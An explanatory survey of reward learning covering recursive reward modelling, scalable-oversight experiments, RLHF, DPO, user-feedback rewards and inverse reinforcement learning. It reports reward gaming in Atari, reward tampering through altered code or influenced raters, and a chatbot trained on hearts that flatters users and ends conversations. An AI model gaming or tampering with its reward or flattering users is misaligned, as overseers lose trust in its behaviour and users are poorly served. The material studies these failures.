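Leike and colleagues expected that people would be unable to judge some tasks, and proposed *recursive reward modelling* for them. A user first trains an agent, $A_1$, on a task simple enough to judge unaided. She then uses $A_1$ to help judge a more capable agent, $A_2$, then $A_2$ to help judge $A_3$, and so on. To train an agent that writes novels, for example, she might use helpers that summarise the plot and check the grammar, so that she doesn't have to read every draft in full. Each helper's task must be narrower and simpler than that of the agent it helps judge, and together the helpers must cover everything that matters, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors would accumulate. If each stage preserved 95% of what the user wanted and the losses compounded, ten stages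 would preserve about 60%.

Recent experiments mostly test the first step, whether help from an AI system makes a judge more accurate. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging ones. Its 32 participants answered 66% of school mathematics questions correctly on their own, 83% after seeing two other people's solutions, and 91% after also seeing two critiques of those solutions. A majority vote among five solvers, which takes about as much work as the version with critiques, reached 82%. On harder questions, for which a language model wrote the solutions and critiques, the critiques added much less. People answered 44% of these questions correctly alone, 69% with the model's solutions, 70% with its critiques as well, and 66% with a further layer of critiques. The model alone had scored 63%, so most of the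 improvement came from seeing its answers.

Critics can also help when the judge is a language model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model propose an answer, a critic agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. That verdict could serve as a reward. Adding the critic improved the verdicts in three of five combinations of models, by roughly 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure of how well the judge identifies both right and wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. The tasks were programming and logic puzzles with computer-verifiable answers, the easiest case for checking a critic's claims.

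Human judges fared worse in an experiment closer to ordinary reward labelling. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items that tested, among other things, whether they could spot factual errors, deception and unsafe actions. Some raters saw a model's three best answers, each with a short rationale. With this help, the accuracy of the raters' majority answers barely changed overall, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items where the model was wrong, which is where human labels are most valuable. When a second model instead divided each task into parts, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items that model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. These are observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. The helpers were also general-purpose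 models not trained to assist judges, so the experiment isn't a full test of recursive reward modelling.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right but did not significantly raise it where the model was wrong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, calls it premature to rank recursive reward modelling against rival methods for agents in commercial use. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported that his colleagues had made little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, despite working on the problem for much of 2025. He was more optimistic about alignment than ever, but mainly because simple interventions were working on models whose output people can still read and understand.

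### A correct reward function exists

Leike and colleagues want the reward model to prevent every kind of misdirected behaviour, including harmful side effects and attempts to avoid being switched off. One might doubt that any reward function could do this. They offer a short proof that one exists. Let a *history* be everything an agent has observed and done so far, and let $H$ be the set of histories in which it behaves as intended. Every few steps, pay the agent

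$$r(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \in H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is its history up to that point. If $H$ is not empty, an agent that earns as much as possible will stay inside it. (The proof also needs $H$ to contain an acceptable response to whatever the user might do, since otherwise no policy could be sure of staying inside.)

This is of little practical help because defining $H$ requires already knowing which behaviour is acceptable. For the hotel assistant, $H$ would be a list of all acceptable conversations. If the user can send any of 1,000 messages at each turn and the assistant can give any of 1,000 replies, there are $10^{36}$ possible six-turn conversations, too many for anyone to sort. A reward model would have to infer the list from a few thousand judgements. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the model might lack the capacity to represent such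 a function, need too much data to learn it, or generalise wrongly to new cases. Even with the right function, training might not produce an agent that behaves accordingly.

### Five ways it could go wrong

Leike and colleagues turn these doubts into five challenges and suggest remedies for each, which they present as directions to explore.

The *amount of feedback* needed may be more than people can provide. Possible ways to reduce it include asking people only about cases where the reward model is uncertain, letting them comment in ordinary language, and collecting judgements at several levels, such as spelling and plot for a novel. Leike and colleagues also speculate that an agent that has already learned concepts like fairness and cooperation would need much less feedback.

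A second difficulty is the *feedback distribution*. As the policy improves, it produces behaviour that the reward model's training examples don't cover. The main remedy is online feedback, where people give feedback on the agent's current behaviour while it trains. The system could also detect unfamiliar situations and defer to a person. Leike and colleagues don't know what a principled solution would look like.

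*Reward hacking* depends on loopholes in the reward, and optimisation makes even small errors matter. Suppose a reward model correctly scores replies from 0 to 5, except for one worthless kind of reply that makes up a thousandth of a random sample and scores 10 instead of 0. The average error on the sample is 0.01, so the model looks almost perfect. But a policy that maximises the score will produce the worthless reply every time, which raises the average error to 10. Loopholes are also hard to rule out in advance because they can resemble creative solutions. For example, the Go program AlphaGo turned a game in its favour with a move that no human would have recommended.

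Leike and colleagues distinguish two forms of reward hacking. In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, as in the example of the worthless reply. Online feedback can correct such mistakes as they appear, and adversarial training, in which another agent searches for them, can find some earlier. In *reward tampering*, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, for instance by changing the code or influencing the people who give feedback. A more accurate reward model wouldn't stop this. Preventing it requires secure software and protected feedback channels, or an agent that plans ahead and judges its plans by its current reward function, and so gains nothing by changing it. Leike and colleagues call the existing examples of tampering somewhat contrived, but say that reward gaming may be the greatest weakness of their approach.

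Some mistakes are *unacceptable outcomes*, which an agent has to avoid without ever trying them. For example, a medical chatbot should learn that recommending a lethal dose is bad without ever doing it. Users could judge hypothetical cases in advance, or a separate model could block certain actions. Blocking an action can be safer than attaching a large penalty to it, since an agent may still take the action if it expects later rewards to outweigh the penalty.

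The last challenge is the *reward-result gap*, the difference between the reward model and the reward that the agent's behaviour appears to optimise. The hotel assistant might have a perfect reward model and still never ask about noise, because it never tried the question during training and so never learned that asking it earns reward. Suggested remedies include adversarial training, better estimates of uncertainty and rewards adapted to the agent's weaknesses.

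### Nine Atari games and a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested several of these ideas on nine Atari games. They combined comparisons with demonstrations because people have little basis for choosing between an untrained policy's clips when all of them look equally aimless. An expert games tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. The policy learned to imitate these, and people or a program then compared 1.7-second clips of its play. The reward model learned from the comparisons as in the earlier Atari experiments, and the policy trained on its scores for 50 million steps while new comparisons came in. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, about nine hours of work at 750 an hour.

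Agents trained with both comparisons and demonstrations beat those trained by imitation alone in seven of the nine games according to the researchers' summary, but in eight according to their detailed results, where Private Eye is the only exception. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, agents without demonstrations made no progress. Ibarz and colleagues describe the results in Pong and Enduro as superhuman, but they used a low standard, the score of the games tester, who averaged −8 points in Pong.

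Most of these comparisons came from a program with access to the true score. Comparisons from human contractors worked as well in most games but clearly worse in three. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised the player's deaths, which the game's own score doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit after the restart. The contractors also made mistakes in 5–10% of their comparisons, which did serious damage only in Montezuma's Revenge. Even in Atari games, then, a reward model may learn what the judges reward from moment to moment, which can differ from what they would want overall.

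Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than one trained with continuing feedback, although a finished reward model should make learning easier because it already incorporates all the judges' feedback. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. The predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the true score collapsed.

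This is a stronger warning than the endless Pong rallies of the previous year, when the comparisons had come only from the start of training. The frozen models here had learned from comparisons collected throughout a successful run, including examples of good play, but the new agents still found loopholes. Ibarz and colleagues attribute part of the problem to timing. A reward model may give roughly the right total reward over a long stretch of play but give it slightly too early or too late, which agents can exploit in some games. When feedback continued, judges could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common. The true score still dropped temporarily in some runs, but hacking persisted only with frozen models.

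The collapse in three of the nine games shows that a rising predicted reward is not evidence of improvement unless someone independently checks the new behaviour. It doesn't show how often a dialogue system trained on a fixed set of ratings would fail in this way.

### Data that nobody has labelled

If feedback has to continue throughout training, its cost matters even more. Leike and colleagues suggest that one way to reduce this cost is to use the huge quantity of video and prose that people have already produced. They say this material contains a great deal of information about human intentions, but most of it lacks good annotations, so it can't serve directly as reward labels. For example, a film may show a woman comforting a friend, with no label to identify which of her words helped.

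Leike and colleagues see two ways to use such data. One is to pay people to annotate it. They estimate that the films on the Internet Movie Database longer than 40 minutes total about 500,000 hours, and that annotating them would cost around $50 million, at ten hours of work per hour of film and $10 an hour. The other is unsupervised learning, in which a model learns general patterns from the data before it is trained on any judgements, or learns to imitate the people in the data. A model could also infer a reward directly from behaviour, although they object that behaviour alone doesn't single out one reward function.

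Ibarz and colleagues had already tried using unlabelled data on a small scale. Every frame the agent sees is an unlabelled example for the reward model, so they applied a leading method for learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled images. It barely reduced the number of comparisons needed and made training less stable. They couldn't tell whether the method worked badly for Atari images in particular or for rewards in general, perhaps because a small change in the image can greatly change the reward. In Pong, for example, a few pixels separate a hit from a miss. Dialogue may well have the same problem, since a hotel confirmation with one wrong digit in the date looks almost identical to a correct one. Paid annotators could catch that error if the log includes the date the user asked for, but their labels would still record their own judgement of the conversation rather than the user's.

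## Explicit feedback on dialogue replies, from annotators and from users

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a language model with the method previously used to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Instead of comparing short video clips, an annotator reads a prompt and several possible replies and picks the best one. The mathematics hardly changes, but the annotator is now judging an answer that somebody else may have wanted, and usually judges a single turn. Some companies have therefore turned to ratings from their own users, who know what they wanted but seldom leave a rating.

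### One score for the whole reply

Developers build the reward model out of a language model. They remove the layer that predicts the next word and add one that outputs a single number. The result reads a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, and gives the entire reply a score $r(x,y)$. If an annotator prefers reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$, the comparison adds

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

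to the loss that training minimises. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this formula, which is the Bradley-Terry loss from the Atari experiments without the sum over steps.

Reading a prompt takes time, so it is efficient to collect several judgements from each reading. Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators for the best of four replies. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had annotators rank four to nine replies, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses.

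As with clips of equal length, the comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change how those replies compare. A reply about hotels that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a reply about train times that scores 1. This does no harm if the system answers one prompt and stops, since it can't choose the prompt. In a longer conversation, however, each reply affects what the user writes next. If a developer added up the scores over all the turns, the total would include these arbitrary amounts, and the policy could learn to steer users towards prompts where the amount is high.

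### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

The next step is to train the policy, which in this case is the language model that writes the replies. Ouyang and colleagues maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ln \pi(z)\big]$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same model before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate replies written by annotators.

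The first term is the reward model's score. The second penalizes the policy for making a reply more likely than it was under the starting model. If the starting model gives a reply once in 1,000 attempts and the policy gives it once in 10, the ratio is 100 and its logarithm is 4.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries of news articles, the reply loses 0.46 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's replies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the last term, $z$ is ordinary text from the model's original training data and $\gamma$ is a weight, not the discount factor. This term rewards the policy for continuing to predict such text well. Without it, the trained models got worse at several public language tests.

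According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from settling on one kind of reply and keeps its replies similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent, because their annotators judged only its style.

For a fixed reward model, and leaving out the last term, the best possible policy has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues give:

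$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula shows how much the penalty protects against reward hacking. Suppose the starting model produces a worthless kind of reply once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model wrongly gives it a score of 10, while every other reply gets 5. With $\beta = 2$ the best policy gives the worthless reply about 1% of the time, with $\beta = 1$ about 13%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ about 96%. The formula doesn't distinguish wrongly high scores from deserved ones, so a strong penalty keeps the worthless reply rare but also limits how much the policy can improve.

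The same formula led to a shortcut. Solved for the reward, it becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \text{an amount that depends only on } x$$

and that amount cancels in any comparison between two replies to one prompt. A developer can therefore put the logarithms straight into the pairwise loss and adjust the policy until it predicts the annotators' choices, with no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced this method and found that it matched or improved on reinforcement learning for summaries and for single-turn dialogue. Since the policy no longer has to produce replies during training, nobody judges what it has learned to write until training is over.

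### From copied sentences to InstructGPT

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, to continue stories and summarize text. For continuing a story in a cheerful style, 5,000 annotator choices among four continuations were enough. Summarization took 60,000 choices, and the trained model mostly learned to copy. It took 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts, and 98% of those in its summaries of news articles, directly from the source. Annotators preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers had told annotators to mark down inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. They suspect that some annotators also checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

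The team had collected those judgements online, on the policy's latest summaries, as in the Atari experiments. This seemed to improve the summaries, which annotators preferred about 64% of the time to those of a model trained only on judgements of the starting model's output. It made no difference for the cheerful stories. Online collection also made the software fragile, and bad annotators were hard to catch before their answers entered the training data. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that working in batches would be better. They would collect judgements, train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, and then start again with the new policy's output.

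Stiennon and colleagues followed this plan for Reddit summaries. They also trained their annotators, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work, until the annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. People preferred the summaries from their smaller model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model several times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

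Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to customers' requests to OpenAI's models, which included stories, brainstorming, questions and some chat. About 40 contractors ranked the replies. Most of these comparisons were between replies from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and feedback was updated only occasionally, rather than continuously as in the 2017 work. Contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting models, called InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

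### What reward models for chat learn from now

Researchers still use human comparisons, but they now also use labels from other sources. *RightDiff* (2026) trains a reward model for conversation, mathematics and code using four public datasets. One of them, HelpSteer3, contains judgements by professional annotators, along with their written explanations. Another, Skywork Reward Preference, contains 80,000 comparisons from several sources. Its makers filtered the data by rule and had people verify it.

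In the other two collections, the labels come from how each pair was made, not from anyone's taste. Math-DPO-10K pairs correct solution steps with incorrect ones, and Code-Preference-Pairs pairs working programs with copies that contain deliberate bugs. Comments that mentioned the error still had to be removed from the code collection, because a reward model could have learned to spot the comment instead of the bug. Pairs like these can teach a reward model to recognize a broken program, but they contain no information about whether the person who asked for the program wanted a shorter one.

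A language model can also compare replies, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model judges them by a written list of principles. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), in a review of earlier work, credits this method with reducing the need for human labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the source of the comparisons determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. If every rejected reply is obviously bad, the reward model may learn about format or refusals but nothing about subtle falsehoods.

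### One turn, judged by somebody else

The robots of 2017 earned reward over whole episodes. In Ouyang and colleagues' training, each episode ends after the policy receives a prompt, writes one reply and gets a score. The hotel assistant therefore faces the same problem as with judging excerpts. If it asks whether anything else matters, the question earns a high score only if the annotator guesses where it would lead.

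Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, criticize common training tools for the same reason, but propose a method that still uses them. A company deploys its assistant, logs complete conversations and records an outcome for each, such as a purchase. For every reply in the log, it computes the return from that turn to the end of the conversation. It then trains a reward model to predict this return, uses the prediction as the score in ordinary single-turn training, and deploys the new policy to collect the next log. If users who were asked about other needs booked more often, the question itself would now score well.

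Jiang and colleagues prove that the approach is sound when the predictions are accurate. If the new policy's replies have at least as high an expected return as the old policy's in every situation, its conversations will turn out at least as well on average. They report that the approach beat other methods in six negotiation tasks, but both negotiators were language models, so the tests don't show how well it would work with people. The method also needs a recorded outcome, and a completed booking would be recorded the same way whether the user got the noisy room or the quiet one.

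It is harder to fix the problem that the annotator is not the user. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt had wanted, and to skip the prompt if they couldn't tell. They acknowledge that the contractors could guess wrong and could not see where a reply would be used. Contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, but most comparisons had only one judge, so the data rarely showed where opinions differed. The contractors' instructions probably affected the model's replies too. InstructGPT tended to hedge when a plain answer was available, and the researchers suspect this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility.

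In some datasets, people talk to language models and rate the replies to their own messages. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses two of these, PRISM and COMMUNITY. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines the PRISM data, in which 1,396 people first stated how much seven qualities of a reply mattered to them and then rated 29,347 replies. People who said they valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong in it, but they did not favour replies that scored higher on measures of that quality computed from the text. A developer who asks users what they want in general will therefore learn little about which concrete features of a reply they will rate highly. Unlike ordinary customers, PRISM's participants had joined a study that asked them for ratings.

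### Asking the caller only when in doubt

If users won't rate every conversation, a system can ask for feedback only where it would help most. Su and colleagues did this in 2016 with a telephone service that recommended restaurants in Cambridge. After each call, a neural network compressed the conversation into 64 numbers. A reward model compared these with earlier calls whose outcomes were known and estimated the chance that the new call had succeeded. If the estimate was between 15% and 85%, the system asked the caller, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" Otherwise it used the estimate. The system asked after every call at first, and narrowed the range to these limits over the first 50 conversations. The policy received the usual hand-written reward, with success determined by either the caller's answer or the reward model's estimate.

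The reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both an estimate and a measure of how uncertain it is. The chance of success is

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the estimate on an internal scale, $s^2$ its variance, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Take a call with $\mu = 2$. If the model has seen many similar calls and $s^2$ is close to 0, then $p$ is 98% and the system doesn't ask. If the call is unlike anything before and $s^2 = 9$, then $p$ drops to 74% and it does. The model also allows for some random error in the answers, so one careless "yes" doesn't overturn the evidence from similar calls.

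The researchers trained three policies on 850 conversations each. The system asked for a rating after 454 of the 2,550 conversations, or 18%, and allowed for ratings being wrong. In the later part of training, callers reported success in 90.9% of its conversations, against 87.1% for a system that asked every time and treated every rating as correct.

The estimates were much more accurate for successes than for failures. In the 2,096 conversations where the system relied on its own estimate, callers reported 204 failures, and the reward model identified only 52% of them. The policy therefore received 20 points for each of about 98 conversations that had not helped the caller. Su and colleagues attribute the missed failures to the training data, where failures became scarce as the policy improved. The experiment shows how to use a small number of answers well, but the callers were paid crowd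 workers who had assigned tasks and answered when asked, so it does not show whether real customers would answer.

### Who leaves a rating

Very few users of chat systems give feedback by pressing a button. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat assistant for software developers over nine weeks. They had about 6,300 conversations, totaling some 36,000 turns, and pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns (0.6%), spread over 2% of conversations.

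A service with millions of users would collect plenty of ratings even if few users left them, but the people who rate are not a random sample. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with a reply, and 0.5% of those satisfied users leave a thumbs-up. This 0.5% is the *propensity*, the chance that a satisfied user leaves a visible signal. If 5% of dissatisfied users leave a thumbs-down, then 100,000 users will produce 400 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down. Only 29% of the ratings are positive, and more users would not change that percentage.

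The true share of satisfied users can't be calculated from the ratings either. A 29% share of positive ratings would mean that 29% of users were satisfied only if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) tested how much outside information helps, using simulated ratings in which dissatisfied users were up to 30 times as likely to respond. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that started with good information about how often thumbs-up arrive, and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them, was off by 4 to 13 points. Similar models without that information were off by 22 to 33 points. A company could get the information by asking a random sample of users for a rating, although some of them would presumably refuse.

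### A heart on one message in a thousand

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the most detailed public account of training on users' ratings. The training signal was the Love Reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message by pressing and holding it. About 0.1% of messages receive one. Han and colleagues call the heart an implicit signal, but it is explicit feedback because users mean it as a judgement. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts correlated most strongly with users returning the following week.

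The team collected a million examples, each with a reply, up to ten earlier turns and a label of 1 if the reply had received a heart or 0 if it had not. They raised the share of hearts to 10%, since a model trained on one heart per 1,000 examples could do well by always predicting no heart. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 to predict the label. This reward model, called P[Love], scores replies one at a time, so it doesn't need pairs. In a separate test on a public set of comparisons, Han and colleagues randomly discarded one reply from every pair and trained on the rest. Accuracy at picking the better reply fell by only about 3%. But every reply in that test had a meaningful label, whereas most of the zeros in the heart data come from users who didn't react.

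Because of those zeros, P[Love] estimates a mixture of two things. If only satisfied users give hearts, then

$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{satisfied}) \times \text{propensity}$$

and the propensity depends on the reply. A correct answer that satisfies 90% of users, with a propensity of 0.1%, gets a heart 0.09% of the time. A warm goodbye that satisfies only 60%, with a propensity of 0.4%, gets one 0.24% of the time. A reward model that predicts hearts perfectly would prefer the goodbye.

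P[Love] predicted hearts well. Han and colleagues used it to score replies from ten earlier updates of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each update's average score with the change in the rate of hearts when real users had tried it. The correlation was 0.95, but with only ten updates the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, and the published chart omits the actual rates. None of the ten updates had been trained to earn hearts, so we can't tell from this result whether the predictions stay accurate once a policy starts to exploit them.

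To find that out, they trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward model with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward model with a weight of 0.3, both trained on annotators' comparisons. They differed in the weight of P[Love], which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, which were messages from real users for P[Love] and attempts to provoke harmful replies for safety. For each prompt, the policy wrote four replies and learned from the best, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Han and colleagues then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

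| Weight of P[Love] | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. For the version with a weight of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues calculated it as though every prompt were independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

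The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The version that gave hearts the most weight learned to end conversations itself. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, then said it again when the user typed more. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions, so an assistant trained this way would presumably find out less about a user's situation.

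Han and colleagues warn against using P[Love] alone because it would give too much weight to one narrow quality, mainly a positive tone. They recommend using it to decide whether to release an update, together with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety. P[Love] was poor at telling true replies from false ones. It also gave justified refusals low scores, since users rarely send a heart in response to a refusal, and filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped.

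*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users of its chatbots often skipped the button after a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. Users also pressed it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, so the reward model could score a reply by recognising the kind of request. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using predicted thumbs-up as a direct reward. They kept it only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies before training on the best.

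## What behaviour alone can reveal about a reward

Few users give explicit feedback such as a heart or a thumbs-up, but all of them leave a record of what they did. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) assumes that whoever produced the recorded behaviour was pursuing a reward, and looks for a reward that would explain that behaviour.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) suggests inferring a reward from behaviour either to teach a machine a skill or to find out what a natural system is trying to achieve. The second use is much more demanding. A machine that copies a skilled person can use any reward that leads to the same behaviour, but a company trying to learn what its customers want needs the right one.

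### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Real behaviour includes detours and mistakes, so a practical method can't assume that people always act optimally. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) presents a method that allows for this and applies it to learning how taxi drivers choose routes. The method describes each route $\zeta$ by a list of 22 counts, $f_\zeta$, such as miles on interstates and number of left turns. The reward of a route is a weighted sum of its counts, $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$, and the task is to find the weights $\theta$.

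Many different mixtures of routes would have the same average counts as the drivers' trips. Ziebart and colleagues choose the mixture that matches those averages and otherwise favours no route over another. Formally, they maximise the entropy of the probabilities $P(\zeta)$:

$$-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) \ln P(\zeta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \tilde{f}, \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1$$

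where $\tilde{f}$ is the drivers' average. To solve this, attach a multiplier to each constraint ($\theta$ for the averages, $\lambda$ for the total) and set the derivative with respect to each $P(\zeta)$ to zero:

$$-\ln P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\zeta + \lambda = 0$$

Rearranging gives

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}}$$

The multipliers $\theta$ are the reward weights. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. Training compares the drivers' average counts with the model's predicted averages. If drivers make two left turns per trip and the model predicts three, the weight on left turns goes down. Training stops when the averages agree.

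The data came from 25 drivers over twelve weeks. The model was given the start and end of 7,403 trips it hadn't seen, and its most likely routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones. Assuming drivers take the fastest route gave 72.4%, and an earlier IRL method gave 75.3%. The problem suited the method because the map contained every available road and the researchers knew each trip's destination. They also discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. A hotel company's log doesn't record everything a customer could have done, or what her goal was.

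The formula is exact only if actions have predictable results. When results are random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation, in which an action's probability depends on the average of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over its possible outcomes. This gives lucky outcomes too much weight. Suppose a user can take a decent room worth 1, or press a "surprise me" button that gives her a perfect room worth 10 one time in 100 and nothing otherwise. The button is worth only 0.1 on average, yet the approximation predicts that she will press it 99% of the time. A chatbot that answers the same request differently each time could cause the same kind of error. In 2010 Ziebart and others proposed a version for random outcomes, based on causal entropy.

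### Seven users in ten keep going

Suppose the hotel assistant shows a list of hotels, after which 70% of users continue and 30% leave. The simplest model has one feature, which is 1 if the user continues and 0 if she leaves. The formula becomes

$$P(\text{continue}) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{e^{\theta} + 1} = 0.7, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

A weight of 0 would predict that half the users continue, which is too few, so training raises the weight to about 0.85, where the prediction reaches 70%. The developer could then use 0.85 in the reward function as the value of continuing.

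However, the calculation assumes a particular level of consistency. With the rationality constant $\beta$ from the comparison model, the prediction is

$$P(\text{continue}) = \frac{e^{\beta r}}{e^{\beta r} + 1}$$

and the log fixes only the product $\beta r$:

| Reward for continuing, $r$ | Consistency, $\beta$ | Predicted share who continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 70% |
| 0.42 | 2 | 70% |
| −0.85 | −1 | 70% |

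Users in the second row care half as much about continuing but pursue what they want twice as consistently. Those in the third row would be better off leaving but tend to continue. More data would make the 70% estimate more precise, but no amount would show which row is correct.

The log also fits a population in which nobody chooses at random. For example, 70% of users might always continue because they need a room, and the other 30% might always leave because they only wanted to see prices. A reward of 0.85 would then not describe any individual user. Ziebart and colleagues likewise learned a single set of weights for all their drivers and called it a collective utility function.

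### What no log can settle

The difficulty remains even if people make no mistakes. If every action earns zero, every action is optimal, so a reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell described the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and Ziebart and colleagues and Leike and colleagues point out that this set always includes zero. In the hotel example, the maximum-entropy model with $\beta = 1$ rules out zero, but only because its assumption about how people err implies that a reward of zero would produce an even split. If all users had the same reward and never made a mistake, a 70–30 split would mean that continuing and leaving were worth exactly the same.

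Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer doesn't know how rational a person is. They start by granting the observer perfect knowledge of the person's policy, $\pi$, meaning what she would do in every situation. That is more than any log could provide. They then describe her by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is whatever process turns her reward into behaviour, with all its biases:

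$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows the policy $\pi$ and has to infer both the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and follow $\pi$. Without an assumption about the planner, behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call the one-line proof trivial.

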